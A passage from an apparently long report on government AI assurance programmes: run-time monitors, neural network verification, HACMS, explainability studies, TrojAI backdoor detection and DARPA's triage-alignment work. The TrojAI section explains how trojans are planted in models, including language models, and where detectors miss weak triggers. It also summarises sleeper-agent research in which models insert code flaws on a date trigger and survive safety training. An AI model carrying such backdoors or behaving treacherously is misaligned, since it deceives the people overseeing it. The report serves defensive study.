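A real monitor needs more margin, although each addition causes more needless interventions. If the monitor checks the position every half second, the aircraft could drift a further 0.75 metres between checks, so the limit falls to 6.25 metres. If the measured position could also be wrong by a metre, the limit falls to 5.25 metres.

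The guarantee also depends on the figures being right. On a wet runway in a strong crosswind, the aircraft might drift at 2.5 metres per second. It would then travel 5 metres in the 2 seconds after crossing the 7-metre line and end up 2 metres off the runway, even if the monitor and the backup both worked as designed. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn that a guarantee based on a model no longer holds if the real machine behaves very differently from the model.

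Engineers may be unable to calculate S in advance for a complicated machine. The monitor can instead repeatedly simulate the backup from the machine's current position and check that it always ends somewhere safe. The backup might stop a car, fly an aeroplane in circles or put a spacecraft into a safe orbit. The simulation gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

With run-time assurance, the safety proof does not have to cover the untrusted controller, so engineers can retrain a neural network controller or replace it with a much larger one without redoing the proof. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for language models, in which a weaker but more trusted model checks a stronger one's work.

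The US Air Force already uses run-time assurance in its fighters, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

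The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots saved and 12 saves, perhaps because the company updated its page later. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to ground collisions and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these collisions. The F-35 has had the system since 2019.

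This is strong evidence because the saves happened in ordinary service. However, Auto GCAS deals with only one hazard, the ground, which is easy to map and does not move. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such work covers immediate dangers such as collisions. A self-driving vehicle could obey every limit meant to prevent those dangers and still accept an order that leaves it without enough fuel or time to finish its mission, or leads it towards a restricted area.

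NASA is now adapting the method to drones that fly over cities. In flight tests that its engineers reported in 2024, small drones carried software that estimated risk during the flight and could start an emergency procedure, by itself or through the pilot. The software ran separately from the unverified autopilot. NASA has also worked with DARPA and the helicopter maker Sikorsky to test hazard-avoidance software in encounters between two highly automated helicopters.

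### Proving how a neural network behaves

Run-time assurance works around a neural network that engineers can't verify. Formal verification addresses the network itself. If f is the network, X is a set of possible inputs and Y is the set of safe outputs, the engineer wants to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

A test can show that a network's output stays within a set Y only for the inputs that someone tries. A verification program searches a set of inputs X for any that gives an output outside Y. If it can show that none exists, it has proved that every input in X gives an output in Y. If it finds one, the engineers have an example of the fault and can use it to retrain the network.

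Much of a neural network is multiplication and addition, which are easy to analyse, but a step between the layers is harder. A common version of this step, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged (on) and replaces negative numbers with zero (off), so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The network behaves differently depending on whether each ReLU is on or off.

An engineer might want to prove that the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always gives outputs between 1 and 2 for inputs between 1 and 2. Two ReLUs allow four combinations of on and off, but every input in this range is positive, so the first ReLU is always on and the second always off. That leaves one combination, in which f(x) = x, so the property holds.

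In a larger network, a program can't rule out so many cases this easily. With n ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Their program, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the combinations. It first treats each ReLU's input and output as unrelated, which leaves only linear equations and limits. It looks for numbers that satisfy these, then corrects the ReLUs whose input and output do not match. It splits the problem into one case with a particular ReLU on and another with it off only when corrections are not enough. Earlier programs of this kind could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

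Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The wider ACAS X family chooses its advice from large tables, which a neural network can compress enough to fit on a small aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network would always give the all-clear when the other aircraft was far enough away, and never when it was close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice.

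These proofs cover single pieces of advice. Aircraft that follow a series of such instructions might still collide, so engineers also need a model of how both aircraft move. DARPA supported later work on this system through its Assured Autonomy programme, whose website lists *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* among its publications.

Scale is still the main obstacle. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network that helps an aircraft follow a runway by camera. It has about 100 layers and over two million adjustable numbers, but is still much smaller than a modern language model. Researchers are still extending Reluplex, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. It is also hard to define a safe output mathematically when the input is a photograph.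 "The other aircraft is more than five kilometres away" is a simple condition on one number, but there is no comparably simple way to define "the picture shows a runway" in terms of thousands of pixels.

### HACMS

DARPA had meanwhile used formal verification on a larger scale, with ordinary software instead of neural networks. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tried to protect whole vehicles from hackers. The programme had three 18-month phases, and DARPA hired a red team to attack the vehicles at the start and after each phase. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an article written partly by DARPA staff, describes the tests.

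| When | Vehicles | What the red team could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All | Six weeks with the documents and source code | It found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took over a small quadcopter in flight |
| After phase 1 | Quadcopter | Wireless attacks, with full knowledge of the system | It could not break in |
| After phase 2 | Quadcopter and helicopter | The same, plus full control of one section of an onboard computer | It destroyed the camera software in that section but could not disrupt the flight |
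| After phase 3 | Helicopter | Malicious software from a maintenance worker or a camera supplier | The helicopter stayed within its permitted area |

In the first phase, the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software as about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it was free of the memory errors that hackers often exploit. They also proved that it would reject any message without the right credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The proof covered only messages that arrived, so an enemy could still jam the radio.

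The second phase was more realistic because some of the software was unverified. The researchers relied on seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof that it works as specified. It divided the computer into sections and kept programs in one section from interfering with the others. The researchers put the camera software and an ordinary Linux operating system in a separate section. The red team had administrator access to that section and could run any program there, but it could not get out.

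The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird. DARPA's *HACMS*, a promotional account, describes the red team attacking it in flight with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it flew. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the helicopter flew a whole route by itself in Arizona in February 2017, and the safety pilot didn't touch the controls. DARPA later applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

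The creators of seL4 wrote about 10,000 lines of code in two person-years, then needed 11 more person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof to show that it was correct. They spent another nine person-years on the tools. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide, and they recommend verifying only the most critical parts of a system.

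Assumptions were another weakness. HACMS, for example, assumed that the hardware was correct. Fisher and colleagues also discuss CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). A researcher who tested compilers with randomly generated programs found errors in an unverified part of CompCert and in its description of the hardware, but found none in the verified middle part after about six years of computer time.

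HACMS did not try to make a machine pursue better goals, and its verified software would still carry out an authorized operator's order to send the quadcopter to the wrong place. But in the second phase, the researchers kept the vehicle safe without proving anything about its camera software, which was in much the same position as an AI system that nobody fully understands. DARPA has since tried to bring such protection to more aircraft. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that its team in PROVERS, a later DARPA programme, had completed its first integration of seL4 with software for autonomous flight.

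### Assured Autonomy

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program was aimed at vehicles that learn, whether in the air, on land or at sea. DARPA argued that existing safety standards were inadequate because they were written for systems that have a human operator and stop learning once in use. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, one team consisted of Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. The team's first test used a Boeing system in which a neural network kept a taxiing aircraft near the centre line of a runway.

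Engineers can look for faults in such a network by testing it in a simulator. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) did this with Boeing's experimental taxiing system in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. Their software varied the conditions in a flight simulator until it found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centre line or left the runway. Retraining the network with these results removed several of the failures, but a search like this can't show that no others remain.

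The Collins team therefore added run-time assurance, which Cofer (2020) described in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. The neural network used a camera to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centre line. Separate monitors estimated the same distance from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and motion sensors. The system used the monitor estimate with the highest confidence, then made the aircraft continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft was less likely to stop on the runway unnecessarily.

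To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained a network poorly, using only morning images of the runway, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. In another test, the team trained a network on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe both times. These were staged failures, and Cofer gave no figures for how often the monitors would miss a danger or stop the aircraft needlessly.

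Cofer also asked whether engineers could always make the monitors and backup simpler to verify than the network. They can on a runway, because satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position directly. For many other tasks, a monitor would have to be nearly as capable as the system it checks in order to recognize a bad decision.

The next test problem was avoiding mid-air collisions. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe a Boeing system that learned by trial and error in a simple simulation, then produced a series of points for the aircraft to fly through. They tested it in a more detailed simulation and on a full-size aeroplane, and reported that its routes met the safety requirements.

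Engineers with DARPA funding also used formal verification on a collision-avoidance network that had flown in a controlled test with two light aircraft. The small network, with two layers of 64 nodes, was meant to keep the aircraft at least 2,000 metres apart. At every approach angle they sampled, the engineers found cases in which the aircraft could have kept that distance but the network steered it closer. They also checked six typical encounters, and in five of them the network could behave in ways they did not expect. In one case, a tiny change in the input switched its advice from a hard left turn to a right turn. The simulated training had probably put the aircraft in such positions too rarely.

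As with Remote Agent, the proof tools found problems that testing had missed. This time the engineers learned about them after the flight and suggested adding the problem cases to the network's training.

The programme mainly produced tools, which DARPA put on a public website for companies and the military to use. This is weaker evidence of adoption than there is for HACMS, whose tools DARPA has used on other military systems.

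### CLARA

DARPA's newest programme in this line is Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA). In *CLARA* (2026), DARPA criticizes the AI industry for building a large language model or similar system first and adding components that reason by explicit rules afterwards, which it considers a limited way to provide safeguards. Whereas run-time assurance leaves the untrusted part of a system unchanged, CLARA, like ANSR, is meant to combine learned models with rule-based reasoning from the start, so that people can check the system's conclusions through logical proofs.

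According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, some teams will develop the methods and others will build software libraries so that the pieces work together. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* reported that the work starts with a feasibility study and that an optional second phase would produce a proof of concept. Possible uses include supply chains, war games, medicine, law and the "kill web", a military term for a network that links sensors to weapons. In an amendment to the call, DARPA (2026) moved the deadline to 17 April and the planned start to 22 June.

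For CLARA, assurance means that people can verify a system and understand its explanations. One applicant asked whether logical proofs would be enough to show that the explanations were good, or whether teams should plan human-subject studies. DARPA answered in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that it expected only the independent evaluators might need ethics approval for such studies. The teams building the systems can therefore offer proofs as explanations without testing them on people. That seems risky because a logically perfect proof can still confuse the person who has to act on it. An earlier DARPA programme on explaining AI did test its explanations on people.

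### The need for a specification

The main objection to all these methods is that they need a written specification and a model of the machine's surroundings. The runway monitor needs the position of the runway's edge and the maximum speed at which the aircraft can drift. Reluplex needs a mathematical description of safe advice. Someone who asks an AI system for help with a business plan or a family quarrel can't supply anything comparable, because there is no formula for honest advice and no reliable model of how the person will react to it.

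A backup is also harder to find for an AI system that doesn't control a vehicle. An aircraft on a runway can usually halt safely, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records might leave them in a worse state than if it had continued.

Specifications are difficult to write even for ordinary software. Fisher and colleagues write that nobody can state concisely what it means for an operating-system core like seL4 to be correct. They contrast seL4 with the compiler CompCert, which has a fairly short definition of success: the translated program must do what the original did.

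The usual reply is that AI is greatly reducing the labour this work requires. AI systems can now write long formal proofs, and a small, well-tested program can check each one, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. If a proof like seL4's, which took 11 person-years, needed only a few weeks of computing, engineers could verify far more software and repeat the proof whenever the software changed. That would have helped with Remote Agent, whose fault was in code that nobody had gone back to check. AI can also draft specifications and ask people about cases they have not thought of. Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's ARIA and a successor to HACMS, depends partly on AI making verification easier in these ways.

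Some errors in CompCert came from a wrong description of the hardware, and making proofs easier to produce would not have prevented them. Easier proofs also don't help when a specification leaves out something important, a problem much like reward misspecification. AI can suggest what might be missing, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. They also have to be careful if the AI that drafts it might have goals of its own.

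The objection is strongest when the aim is to prove that an AI system will behave well in general, and I don't expect making proofs easier to produce to overcome it alone.

A company can set narrow limits on an AI agent, such as forbidding it to spend more than £500, open a network connection or change the software that monitors it. Engineers can then try to prove that the surrounding software enforces those limits whatever the agent does. HACMS protected its helicopter from the camera software in this way. Such a proof would not show whether the agent's advice was good, so someone would still have to judge that.

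## Controlled experiments on human oversight of AI

Since 2017, DARPA and IARPA have funded three large programmes that bear on how people can tell good AI advice from bad. Explainable AI gave people reasons for a machine's decisions, TrojAI searched finished models for sabotage, and In the Moment tried to match a machine's priorities to those of the person relying on it. Researchers in all three either compared their methods with an alternative or tested them on unseen cases.

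### Explainable AI

DARPA announced its Explainable AI (XAI) program in 2016, and research teams worked on it from 2017 to 2021. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still predicted well, and better ways of presenting the explanations. It needed both because a model can be completely open to inspection and still be impossible to understand. Most people can follow a small decision tree, which is a chart of questions that leads to an answer, but not one with thousands of questions.

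Because of its mission, DARPA wanted explanations for the people who use AI, such as an analyst deciding which of a system's findings to pass on, or an operator deciding whether to send out an autonomous vehicle. These people have little time and usually no training in machine learning. The programme's stated aim, quoted in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), was to help them "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

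The word "appropriately" matters because more trust can lead to more errors. Suppose a system labels 100 aerial photographs and gets 80 right. An analyst who checks its work corrects 10 of the 20 mistakes, so 90 labels end up right. The system then starts giving reasons for its labels, and the reasons are so convincing that she accepts every label. She now trusts the system more, but only 80 labels are right.

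Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves, and another group studied the psychology of explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a long review written for the programme, has a chapter and an appendix on evaluating such systems with human participants.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports an experiment in which a team tested its explanations of an AI helper's behaviour in StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Participants played a custom version of the game alone, with the helper, and with the helper after seeing the explanations. The helper was useful in some situations and poor in others, and participants could choose when to use it, so they had a good reason to learn its weaknesses. The researchers recorded how well people played and what they believed about the helper. This is a better test than asking people whether they like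 an explanation, although practice alone may also improve their play.

The team found the experience rather humbling. It struggled to explain very technical systems in plain language, and participants formed badly mistaken ideas of how the AI worked, which were hard to correct. Many AI players that seemed to perform well were so brittle that there was little sensible to explain.

David Gunning, who started the programme at DARPA, published a retrospective with his colleagues in 2021. The teams had run studies with more than 12,000 people, mostly online and unsupervised. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading an explanation could make them do worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. An operator under time pressure may therefore be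 better off with no explanation for routine decisions and a short one for doubtful cases, if the system can identify them.

Research outside the programme shows a similar gap between trust and performance. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explanations and trust. But greater trust does not necessarily mean better performance, and the analyst with the photographs also trusted her system more. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found that such tests were still rather rare and made little use of psychology or the social sciences.

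### Explanations that persuade without being faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the decision. Most methods construct an explanation after the decision, and nothing guarantees that it matches the model's reasoning. For example, a classifier might tell wolves from dogs by detecting snow in the background. If the explanation given were "long snout, upright ears", most users would accept it and wrongly expect the classifier to work just as well on photos without snow.

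Critics of XAI argue that users can't detect this kind of error, so their approval is no evidence that an explanation is true. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* also cites Adamson's more basic criticism that the programme assumed from the start that researchers could show how AI decisions might be explained.

The programme's researchers responded mainly by testing what people could do with an explanation. If a false explanation led someone to use the StarCraft helper in the wrong situations, they would tend to play worse, and the researchers would notice. The same team also based its explanations on causal models, which give checkable predictions of how the AI's behaviour would change if something in the game changed.

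This reply works for situations that come up in the experiment, but the wolf classifier would do well in any user study held in winter. General-purpose models make the problem worse because they are used in far more situations than a study can cover. They can also generate a fluent reason for almost any answer, whether or not it describes the computation that produced the answer. The results on reading effort and misplaced trust probably still apply, because they are mostly about people, who have changed much less than AI since 2021.

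User studies are least able to detect deliberate sabotage. A saboteur can make a model behave normally until it receives a secret signal, so participants would have nothing unusual to notice.

### TrojAI

IARPA began TrojAI to look for sabotage of this kind. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a road-sign classifier might identify every sign correctly except a stop sign with a small yellow sticker, which it mistakes for a speed limit sign. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the trojan because only the person who planted it knows about the sticker.

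The programme started in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes its results. IARPA was mainly concerned about models from outside suppliers or public websites. The buyer of such a model seldom sees its training data. IARPA therefore asked for software that could inspect a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan.

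The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, ran the tests with help from other research centres. Over the programme, the evaluators trained 19,264 models and planted trojans in about half of them. Each round of testing worked roughly like this:

1. The evaluators chose a task, such as recognizing images, and trained clean and trojaned models for it. To plant an image trojan, they added the trigger to some of the training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures.
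2. They released some of the models to the public and kept the rest secret.
3. Each team built a detector from the public models and sent it to NIST as a self-contained program.
4. NIST ran the detector on the secret models, on computers with no internet connection, and posted its score on a public leaderboard. Teams could try again about every 12 hours.
5. In most rounds, the evaluators also held back a second secret set, to check whether repeated attempts had merely tuned a detector to the first.

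In DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, the engineers who built the runway monitors also staged the failures used to test them. TrojAI's teams did not have this advantage, because other people hid the trojans.

The evaluators also had to make sure that the detectors were finding trojans and not just bad models, since a poorly trained classifier may mistake one sign for another without any sabotage. They therefore used accurate models and tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model that has already been trained.

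Scoring also caused problems. At first, NIST ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy. If a detector estimates a probability p that a model contains a trojan, its penalty is −ln(p) when the model has one and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 at p = 0.9, 4.6 at p = 0.99, and infinite at p = 1. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without helping them find more trojans. This was a small case of reward misspecification, and the evaluators eventually changed the main measure.

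The new measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

Teams mostly used two methods. Weight analysis looks for odd patterns in the numbers that make up the model, without running it. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when there are similar models to compare them with. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For a classifier f and a possible target label t, the detector searches for a small change δ such that

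f(x + δ) = t for nearly every input x.

Getting a clean model to classify every picture as a speed limit sign usually takes a large change to the pictures. If a small patch is enough, the model probably has a trojan. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, although it needs much more computing. The table gives some of the best results they list for it.

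| Task and date of round | Models in the first secret set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Moving through a simulated world, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious Android apps, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
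| Spotting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These results are strong, particularly in the earlier rounds with hundreds of models. But they make the method look somewhat better than it is, since it gave acceptable results in only a little over half of the programme's rounds.

The perfect score on language models calls for more caution because 12 models cover very few of the ways to hide a trigger. Luck is unlikely to explain any one detector's perfect score. If half of the models had trojans, a detector that guessed which six would be right only once in 924 attempts on average.

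### Where the detectors failed

For the official test of language model detectors, the evaluators accepted a trojaned model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They then ran each team's best detector on 12 models whose trojans were too weak to meet this standard. Four of these detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 on the official test, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

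That failure is serious because a saboteur may not need a reliable trigger. If a trigger that makes a model leak a password works one time in five, the saboteur can try it twenty times. But weak triggers did not always defeat the detectors. On the question-answering models of 2023, the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

The evaluators also tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, and several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One group's detectors generalized better as the programme went on, but detectors remained very sensitive to training details, such as the learning rate, that a buyer may not know.

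False alarms were a problem throughout. A clean model can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake them for trojans. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". An attacker might be able to exploit them, so a false alarm of this kind can still reveal a real weakness.

False alarms would be a bigger problem for a real buyer than the leaderboard suggests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, half of them trojaned, it would flag 450 correctly and 50 wrongly. But if only 10 of the 1,000 had trojans, it would flag 9 correctly and 99 wrongly, so someone would have to investigate 108 models to find the 9 trojaned ones.

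Seeing the trigger would help an investigator, and the evaluators tested whether people could recognize it. They developed a method that makes pictures of reconstructed triggers clearer and entered it in a 2024 competition, where 100 survey participants tried to identify each trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. About 92% of participants recognized a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but only 17% recognized a strawberry and 5% a wood-grain texture. The method ranked second on average, so most of the competing methods produced pictures that were even harder to recognize.

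Removing a trojan without damaging the model proved difficult as well. The programme measured success by a score called fidelity, which for a trojaned model is

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

where S is how often the trigger works, A is the model's accuracy on normal inputs, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts a trigger's success from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85. On a set of image classifiers, a simple method that deleted parts of the network scored 0.52. A more elaborate one that corrected the network's internal signals scored above 0.9. Even so, nobody could be sure that a repaired model was clean.

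TrojAI's results apply only partly to today's general-purpose models. The largest model in the programme had 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the strongest current systems are far larger. Reese and colleagues regard such models as an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible text inputs to search and the trigger could be a whole topic, such as computer science, rather than a fixed phrase. Both of the main detection methods also need a copy of the model, which customers who use a commercial model over the internet don't have.

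Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal signals, produced one of the more hopeful results. In the 2024 language models, they usually detected active trojans, with a median AUC of 0.993, and the signal was generally clear by the fourth layer. But the evaluators trained the probes on examples of the trojans in action, which a buyer wouldn't have.

The evaluators also looked for "treacherous turns", in which a machine behaves well until it can gain by misbehaving. Alignment researchers worry that a capable AI might learn to do this without anyone intending it. None of the machines learned such behaviour by itself in the simulated environments tested, but this is weak reassurance because the machines were much simpler than a modern language model. The evaluators could also easily plant the behaviour. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had meanwhile trained language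 models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger better.

### In the Moment

DARPA started In the Moment in 2022 for decisions on which trusted experts disagree, such as which of two badly wounded people a medic should treat when there is time for only one. These decisions may have no right answer to compare a machine's choice with, whereas TrojAI's evaluators knew which models had trojans and could mark every answer right or wrong. DARPA (2022) proposed to measure how closely a machine's decisions matched those of a trusted person. It also planned to show people the decisions of matched machines, unmatched machines and humans, without saying which was which, and see whom they would delegate to.

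DARPA's mission determined the programme's setting and ultimate aim. Battlefield medics can face more casualties than they can treat, and the programme aimed to build software that could take over some decisions with no human in the loop. DARPA (2023) planned to begin with triage (sorting casualties by priority) in small units, then move to mass casualties. Some teams measured people's priorities, others built the automated decision-makers, and CACI, a defence contractor, led the evaluation.

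The researchers measured priorities with short scenarios. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a dataset in which each scenario has some background, a question and several choices. Each choice is typical of someone with a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. Most of the scenarios test only one attribute.

A team can then set a language model to match a person's level of each attribute, sometimes just by describing that level in the prompt. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example with two casualties, a thief and the person who tried to stop the theft. An ordinary model treated the thief first because of the severity of the injuries. When the researchers told it to weigh moral desert heavily, it treated the other person first.

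McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report the main results with military medical staff. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64. They measured four attributes:

- how far someone favours patients who were not to blame for the situation;
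- how far someone favours members of their own unit;
- how much weight someone gives to their own safety;
- whether someone would rather search for more casualties or stay with the current ones.

Each participant first worked through the scenarios. The researchers then picked the automated decision-makers whose priorities were closest to and furthest from that person's. They showed the participant decisions by these two and by an unadjusted baseline model, and asked them to rate their trust in each. The alignment score measured how closely the machine's decisions agreed with the participant's own.

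People trusted machines more when the machines agreed with them, but the relationship was fairly weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the machine matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Participants showed a clearer preference when they had to delegate to either the aligned machine or the baseline, picking the aligned one 85% of the time.

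These two results are compatible, since even a slight preference can decide a forced choice. But a forced choice between two machines does not show that a medic would hand over the decision at all. The choice would have been more informative if participants could have refused both machines, or if the options had included a human colleague, as DARPA had first planned. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because McVay's co-authors included staff of Kitware, which built aligned systems for the programme, and of BBN, which helped to measure people's priorities.

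An earlier kind of experiment links the programme to XAI. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 263 civilians with no medical training to three groups. One group saw explanations of the machine's triage decisions, another could click a button to see them, and the third got none. Each participant rated machines that made the same choice as they did or the opposite one.

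When the machine made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Without explanations, the odds were 0.64 times those in the group with the button, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues nevertheless treat it as support for explanations, and suggest that these worked best when people already agreed with the machine. Their estimates, however, show a larger effect among people who disagreed, for whom having no explanation multiplied the odds by 0.64, compared with about 0.9 for those who agreed. Neither figure is precise enough to settle the question, so the safest conclusion is that agreement increased trust and the effect of explanations remains uncertain.

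Neither experiment tested whether the trust was deserved. A machine with the same priorities as a medic might still misread a pulse, and people who trust it more may be slower to notice. The participants' priorities could also be bad. The First Geneva Convention allows priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons, so a machine that copied a medic's preference for treating his own unit first could break the law.

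*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that people can sensibly delegate to an agent whose values differ from theirs if it knows more or can do things they can't. People use financial advisers, for example, despite fees they would rather not pay. A medic might likewise do better with a machine that has slightly different priorities but can monitor the vital signs of fifty casualties at once. Delegating every possible decision, however, requires almost perfect alignment.

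The results apply to general-purpose models more directly than those of XAI or TrojAI, because the decision-makers were language models. McVay and colleagues found that the method worked with models from different developers, including Mistral and DeepSeek. In a virtual-reality exercise, the scenario scores also predicted how people behaved when they could move around and choose their own actions. But four attributes are a very small part of what someone might want from an AI assistant, so the list may omit something that matters, as with Abbeel and Ng's driving features. It is also hard to tell whether the measurements are right, because there is no known true value to check them against, as *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) discusses.

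British military medics took part in further trials in October 2025. According to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, they learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI, which should reduce the effect of any prejudice for or against machines. The analysis was still under way when the article appeared. The programme's second phase began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, and extends the work to cybersecurity. Cybersecurity should be a harder test, because an attacker can study the machine's priorities and exploit them.

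### ASIMOV and AI Quantified

Two newer DARPA programmes also aim to improve how people test AI, but neither appears to have published results yet. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for ASIMOV, which aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and whether an autonomous system is ready to do it. Unlike In the Moment, which used one person's priorities as its standard, ASIMOV is meant to find a standard based on wider military values.

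DARPA's AI Quantified programme deals more directly with general-purpose models. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* argues that a model that passes a test may fail if the questions are slightly reworded, so test scores alone cannot guarantee how it will behave elsewhere. The programme's hypothesis is that mathematics and better measurement can together provide such guarantees. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked one set of teams to develop the theory and another to test it on AI models at scale. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract for part of the testing. A useful guarantee would have to cover untested inputs, including the rare triggers that TrojAI's best detectors sometimes missed.

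## Calls for proposals in the United States

Agencies write calls for proposals before anyone knows which projects will succeed, so a call is good evidence of what an agency wanted. Two American programmes address alignment more explicitly than those that funded autonomous aircraft and trojan detectors. NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with two philanthropies, and DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge in 2026 to serve national security. Both programmes cover reward misspecification, so comparing their calls shows how an agency's mission can change how it words a research question.

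### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF published its call on 27 February 2023, with deadlines on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that gave away most of its money on Open Philanthropy's advice. NSF planned to award $20 million, half in each of two fiscal years, with part of the money to come from its partners. The programme was small for an agency that now says it invests over $700 million a year in AI.

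NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and "Synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four. Only American universities and non-profit organizations could apply.

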